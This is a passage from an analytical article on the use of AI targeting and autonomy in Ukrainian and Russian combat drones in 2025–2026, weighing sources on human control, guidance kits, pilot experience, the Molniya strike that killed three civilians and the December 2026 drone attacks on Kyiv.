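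Altman then asked whether Fire Point had a man in the loop or on the loop. "Both," Terekh said. When he asked for more detail about the last phase of an attack, she said there were several versions and the company was mostly still collecting data. She said the AI could help "correct and lead the aircraft" after a long loss of connection because it had target recognition and final targeting, but that "it should still be human-in-the-loop at this moment."

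Once a drone loses its connection to its pilot, any human control has to come from an earlier decision, so it is important to know what that decision covered.

Suppose an operator chooses one storage tank at a refinery before launch. The drone loses contact, matches its camera picture to the map and hits that tank. A person chose the target and the software only improved the aim, so it is reasonable to say a human was in the loop, although nobody could have called off the strike if a fire crew had arrived in the meantime.

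Suppose the operator approves any fuel truck on a stretch of road, and the drone loses contact before it finds one. If it then recognizes a truck and attacks, the software has chosen the target, and the operator has approved only the type of target and the place. Nobody approved that particular attack or could have stopped it, so the human is neither in the loop nor on it. Fire Point could avoid this by making the drone break off whenever it can't reach an operator, but then a Russian jammer could defeat the attack just by cutting the link.

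Terekh's answers don't show which of these arrangements Fire Point uses. Map-matching fits the storage tank, while "target recognition" could also fit the truck. Her "should" describes a rule, much like the Azov officer's policy, and Altman went on to ask about the future, not about what the drone does when nobody answers. Terekh also had weapons to sell, and she told Altman that most European countries were interested in Fire Point's products and that talks with others were under way. Human control and the ability to keep working under jamming are both selling points with many governments.

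### Zones where AI alone would decide

Terekh's "perfect scenario" went far beyond her current products. Countries might build "drone walls" or run kill zones "where the decision-making would be solely on AI," rather than rely only on nuclear weapons for deterrence. She favored this because, she said, Russian agents had infiltrated foreign governments and somebody had then sabotaged a fair response to Russian aggression, whereas an AI could respond at once. She acknowledged drawbacks and said it was an open question how much responsibility people could hand over.

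The proposal would remove an official who might block a justified response but might also block a mistaken one. An automatic system deters only if the enemy believes that nobody can switch it off, but if nobody can, a false alarm becomes much more dangerous. NPR reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned of the same prospect, saying AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

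Kupriienko had proposed a more limited version in 2024, mainly for fights between drones that happen too fast for human approval. A person would mark out a block of airspace, declare everything inside it hostile and take responsibility for any collateral damage. The system would then act alone inside that airspace. Terekh did not say who would set the borders of her zones or take responsibility for mistakes.

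A zone run by AI alone is easier to justify in the air, where an intruder may well be another drone, than on the ground, where soldiers surrender and civilians stay behind. De Cubber told RFE/RL that "you wouldn't want" an algorithm trained on military buses to apply what it had learned to school buses. In such a zone, no human would be watching the screen to catch that mistake.

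## Does other evidence support what they told him?

A week after Altman spoke to Yas, the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, published a similar judgment that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale as of early June 2025. The institute based this on news reports, official statements and comments from soldiers and drone makers, not on a count of drones or strikes.

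The answer also depends on what the Institute means by AI. It mostly uses the term for drones that select their own targets and adapt to events, and treats target lock as machine learning, which handles narrower tasks. SETH would count as machine learning because it needs a crew to mark the target. But the Institute added that neither army had deployed even limited AI functions at scale.

It gave different reasons for the two countries. Ukraine was short of money, computing power and people with AI experience, and its government was trying to catch up with Russia's production of fiber-optic drones. Russia had reportedly invested about $3 billion in aircraft companies over two years, but it had no equivalent of Delta, the Ukrainian system that gathers data from drones, satellites and sensors along the front. Developers need such data to train software to distinguish targets and avoid friendly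 drones.

One Ukrainian manufacturer said terminal guidance normally worked on winged drones that fly longer distances, but that crews struggled to bring quadcopters close enough to a target to use it. Like Yas, this manufacturer called the technology "raw."

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, had come to much the same view. Its paper *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes significant progress in partial autonomy but calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration. The Institute cites CSIS in support of its own finding, so the two papers are not independent confirmations.

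### Guidance kits and their price

In July 2025 the American company Auterion announced that it would supply 33,000 AI guidance kits for Ukrainian drones under a $50 million Pentagon contract. Once a pilot has flown a drone to within a kilometer of a target, the kit lets the drone track and hit it. Ukraine planned to buy 4.5 million FPV drones that year, according to Hunder and Balmforth of Reuters, so the kits would have equipped about 0.7 percent of them.

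That percentage covers one supplier, and Ukraine had dozens of guidance systems. It also measures promised deliveries rather than use, and a kit may sit in a warehouse or fly on a drone that crashes before the pilot can lock onto anything. Auterion said it had already shipped thousands of kits and that the new order was more than ten times larger, which suggests its earlier deliveries were very small compared with Ukraine's drone purchases.

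Price may have slowed adoption. The Pentagon contract works out to about $1,500 per kit, though the money may also cover other things. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, put the cost of a simple targeting system at about $150 per drone.

Suppose an FPV drone costs $500 and hits its target 20 percent of the time, so that each hit costs $2,500. A $150 system pays for itself only if it raises the hit rate to at least 26 percent, and a $1,500 kit only if it raises it to at least 80 percent. Euromaidan Press reports that when add-ons were expensive, pilots often bought another drone instead. An expensive kit may still be worth buying if the target is valuable and an ordinary drone has almost no chance of getting through the jamming.

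### What pilots said about target lock

*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025) describes a target of that kind. "Mex," a pilot in Ukraine's 58th brigade, recounted a 20-kilometer flight against what appeared to be a Russian tank. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said.

Mex's system did more than follow a patch of contrast. Its developers had trained it on motorcycles, cars and other objects, and Mex said he could set a point from two or three kilometers away and the system would adjust to the car. This is useful when the picture is poor, but it gives the software a small part in choosing the target. If several vehicles were close together, it could presumably choose the wrong one.

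"Bohdan," a pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade, was much less impressed. His unit had tested AI targeting, and he called it "still raw, unfinished tech" that did badly against moving targets such as a vehicle on uneven ground. The Euromaidan Press article that quotes him is undated, but it includes a photograph from July 2025 and places the war in its fourth year, so it probably appeared in the second half of 2025, within months of Mex's comments.

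Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, described similar problems. Trees confused the software, and it could mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle. In one operation in the Kharkiv region, his team sent drones with AI targeting against a hidden vehicle, but the AI came on only after the first hit. Volkov found these systems most useful when a target was already burning and easy to see.

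These accounts don't necessarily conflict. Mex described one success against a large object, while Bohdan and Volkov described what usually happened in their units. The units may also have had different products. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the guidance developer Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024, and that interest had collapsed by June. He blamed a company that sold cheap kits without training, and said soldiers set them up badly. Sakharchuk sells a competing product, but his account would explain why a technology that some pilots found essential had a poor reputation with others.

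Lyuba Shipovich, head of the Ukrainian organization Dignitas, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting worked best 40 to 120 kilometers from the front, against fixed, valuable targets such as radars and air defenses. There was less risk of hitting friendly troops at that distance. Units at the front generally avoided AI.

### Wider use in 2026

By January 2026 both armies had drones that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack by themselves, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation. The larger change came that spring, in the area behind the front where Shipovich had said the technology worked best.

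*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) says Ukraine began putting AI targeting on FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and on longer-range winged drones in 2026. Starting in the spring, these winged drones attacked Russian supply convoys across a zone about 150 miles deep. One was the Hornet, made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company, Swift Beat. Axe's account fits what the Azov officer told Altman in June about drones over Russian supply roads.

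Axe argues that AI has "largely solved" the jamming problem that Jajcay described. His article says Ukraine makes millions of FPV drones and tens of thousands of the longer-range type each year, but not how many carry AI or how often they hit their targets. A Euromaidan Press headline from the same spring says AI drones were hunting Russian supply vans despite jamming. Axe wrote that article too, so it adds little independent support.

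The advantage may also have been short-lived. In early December Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, cited a Ukrainian officer who said that light mid-range drones, with warheads of up to 5 kilograms, could no longer disrupt logistics, and that FPV drones and larger aircraft with warheads of at least 20 kilograms now caused most of the disruption. The officer did not name the Hornet or say that its guidance had failed. But the remark weakens the Azov officer's claim in June that Russia had no effective answer, because a drone that can recognize a truck may still be too small, or too easy to shoot down, to disrupt logistics.

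Short-range drones with target lock had spread further by the autumn. In October 2026 NPR reported that dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's Lupynis-10-TFL-1. We can't tell from this how many of the drones were in use, because the number per unit could vary widely. The drone's small computer runs a neural network that developers trained on hours of combat footage to recognize vehicles, tanks and flying objects. The head of the company's test team told NPR that people select the target.

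The company's progress toward fuller autonomy had been slower. In the summer of 2025 its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told WhoWhatWhy that it was already testing drones that took off, identified targets and pursued them on their own, and that it was only a matter of time before they reached the front. The drone that NPR watched more than a year later still needed a pilot to lock on, though the company may have other products in use.

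Target recognition seems to have improved. A speaker in an October report by RFE/RL's Ukrainian service said AI could detect a target from a kilometer away when the operator might not see it at all. In May 2025, the manufacturer cited by the Institute had said FPV cameras could not recognize targets at half that distance. The speaker didn't give a false detection rate, which matters more when the operator can't see the object well enough to check.

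### What Ukrainian officials meant by full integration

Some officials' predictions can make the technology sound further away than it is because they concern a different goal. Danylo Tsvok heads the Defense Ministry's AI center, which opened in March 2026. He says in Gatopoulos and Arhirova's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* that tightly integrated hardware and software could secure the front lines within three to five years. He was describing a network that joins weapons and data across the whole battlefield. A drone can steer itself into a truck, or even choose the truck, long before such a network exists.

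Tsvok also said the aim was efficiency, not "100% autonomy." A later Reuters interview by Hunder, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, describes drones as "still mostly flown by pilots" and says Ukraine keeps a human in the loop on combat decisions. But Tsvok expected that AI could eventually become faster than people, and that waiting for their approval would then slow the system down. Hrytseniuk had already given Altman the same reason for moving people from in the loop to on the loop with interceptors.

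Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, expected the change sooner. He predicted that by 2027 armies would fully or partly remove people from decisions about attacking targets. The prediction is easy to fulfill because it includes partial removal, and it had arguably come true for some drones by the end of 2026.

### Russia's V2U and the Molniya strike

In 2025 the strongest evidence of a drone that chose its own targets came from Russian drones. On May 18 a Ukrainian expert on radio warfare observed six of them flying together, with wings in different colors so they could recognize one another. The Institute for the Study of War doesn't name the model, but the institute's description fits the V2U, an attack drone with a 3-kilogram warhead and a range of up to 80 kilometers. The V2U carried a high-resolution camera, a laser rangefinder and a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer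 that can process video on board.

According to the reports the Institute collected, the drone navigated by the terrain below it, then detected, classified and selected a target, and didn't need an operator to approve the strike. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* similarly describes a V2U that Ukrainian forces intercepted near Pokrovsk in October 2025.

Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 V2U drones a day in tests. That is a lot for an experiment, but the two armies launch thousands of drones daily. Even if the total were only 2,000, fifty would be 2.5 percent. These launches are therefore compatible with the Institute's finding that neither army used AI drones at scale.

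The main weakness of this evidence is that a drone's parts show only what it could have done on a particular flight. A Jetson can choose targets, but it can also compare the ground with a map or follow an object a person has marked. Euromaidan Press adds that the drones in the group of six carried 4G modems. These might only have sent back pictures, or they might have let an operator approve or correct an attack.

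Evidence from a strike on July 6, 2026 doesn't have that weakness. A Molniya, a small winged Russian drone, exploded near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) names them as Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. The New York Times published its investigation of the strike on August 24.

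Kun.uz's *Toʻliq sunʼiy intellekt boshqaruvidagi Rossiya droni Ukrainada 3 nafar tinch aholini oʻldirgan* (2026) gives the newspaper's reasons for calling the drone autonomous. Specialists examined the wreckage of it and other Molniyas sent against the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The Molniya that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals back to base. Inside the wreckage, investigators found Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. According to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but buyers can get them through resale markets.

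*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators could also read the drone's object-recognition code because it was unencrypted. The drone had no antenna, so no person could have marked a target in its picture during the flight. A drone that only had to reach fixed coordinates would not need software to recognize objects. Together, these facts make a much better case that the drone chose its own target than the computer alone does.

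It is unclear how much of the target selection was left to the drone's software. Operators had directed the drone toward a specific place, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). If that place was a whole district, the software selected the gas station, but if it was the gas station itself, the software may only have improved the aim.

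The deaths are also weak evidence of how well the software identifies targets. The drone struck a wall before it reached the gas station, and the explosion scattered fragments. A human pilot could have hit the same wall. El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons without human involvement, while some experts think such weapons are safer, a dispute this strike can't settle.

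Many outlets covered the strike, but their accounts come from the same New York Times article, which relied largely on Ukrainian officials and investigators. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) attributes the conclusion to Ukraine. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, says only that the strike "may be" Russia's first use of a drone that relied entirely on AI to target and detonate. If the reports about the V2U are accurate, Russia had been launching such drones for more than a year before the Molniya strike, which was instead the first for which investigators documented civilian deaths.

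### The attacks on Kyiv in December 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Russia was also using radio to keep people in control of long-range drones. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, describes drones over Kyiv with cameras and mesh networks, in which each drone can relay signals to the next.

Ukraine responded with jamming. On December 2, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs, killing nine people and injuring 47. They damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German Embassy. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, the radio expert known as Flash who now advises Ukraine's president, explained why the strikes were so scattered. He said one Ukrainian system blocked satellite navigation over the city and another blocked radio control, so the drones relied on their own guidance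 and struck "anywhere."

A drone that loses its pilot at the front usually falls in a field, but over Kyiv almost any target it selects will be a building. Beskrestnov said that a Shahed normally searches for a target until it runs out of fuel, but Russia used a different algorithm on December 2, he said. The next day, drones killed at least five more people in Kyiv, four of them at a shopping center, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Vlasti.net.

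Other Ukrainian officials explain the pattern differently. In the same summary, Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the president's office, accuses Russia of openly targeting diplomatic missions, and the analyst Rob Lee sees strikes on central Kyiv as a sign that Moscow will take greater risks. If Russia aimed at the embassy, the drone's guidance worked and the target wasn't random. Both explanations could be partly right if Russia chose the city center and the software selected the building. Beskrestnov based his explanation on the jamming and the pattern of hits, but wreckage like the Molniya's would be better evidence.

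According to Kryzhanivska, the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin thinks the attacks were also tests. He estimates that Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours, partly to calibrate camera guidance and to study the results in videos that residents posted. Cameras get a clearer picture in daylight, which fits this idea, but daylight attacks would also frighten more people on the streets.

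The hardware for such guidance has become cheap. Some Russian systems run on a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer, or a Chinese equivalent for about $100. The Institute's 2025 argument that AI drones needed a great deal of computing power is therefore partly out of date. Developers may still need that much power to train the software, but not to run it on each drone.

### Which of the 2025 accounts still hold

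Other evidence supports Yas's description of SETH. Bohdan, Volkov and the manufacturer cited by the Institute all found the same weaknesses in 2025, and none of them was promoting SETH or competing with it in Altman's interview. In October 2026, The Fourth Law's drone still divided the work as Yas had described, with a person marking the target and software steering. Shipovich's remark that frontline units avoided AI also supports Yas's worry about friendly fire, although Yas was talking about armed ground robots.

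That description no longer fits some other drones. In May 2025, a reader could reasonably have concluded from Yas's account that combat drones could lock onto targets but not find them. By the summer of 2026, his own corps had drones that could recognize and attack vehicles without an operator, and investigators had found similar software in the Molniya.

Fairlamb's estimate of "one operator, one drone" for most so-called swarms was still a fair description a year later. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026), published on July 20, says every drone still needed at least one human operator. Five weeks later, Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarized the New York Times investigation, so the earlier statement was too absolute. But in September, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) still concluded that AI could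 not fully replace the operator.

These sources don't support her larger claim that one person could fly "tens" of drones with Swarmer's software. The Russian groups had about six drones each, and it isn't clear that the Molniyas coordinated at all. Six drones launched together with the same software could arrive as a group without exchanging messages.
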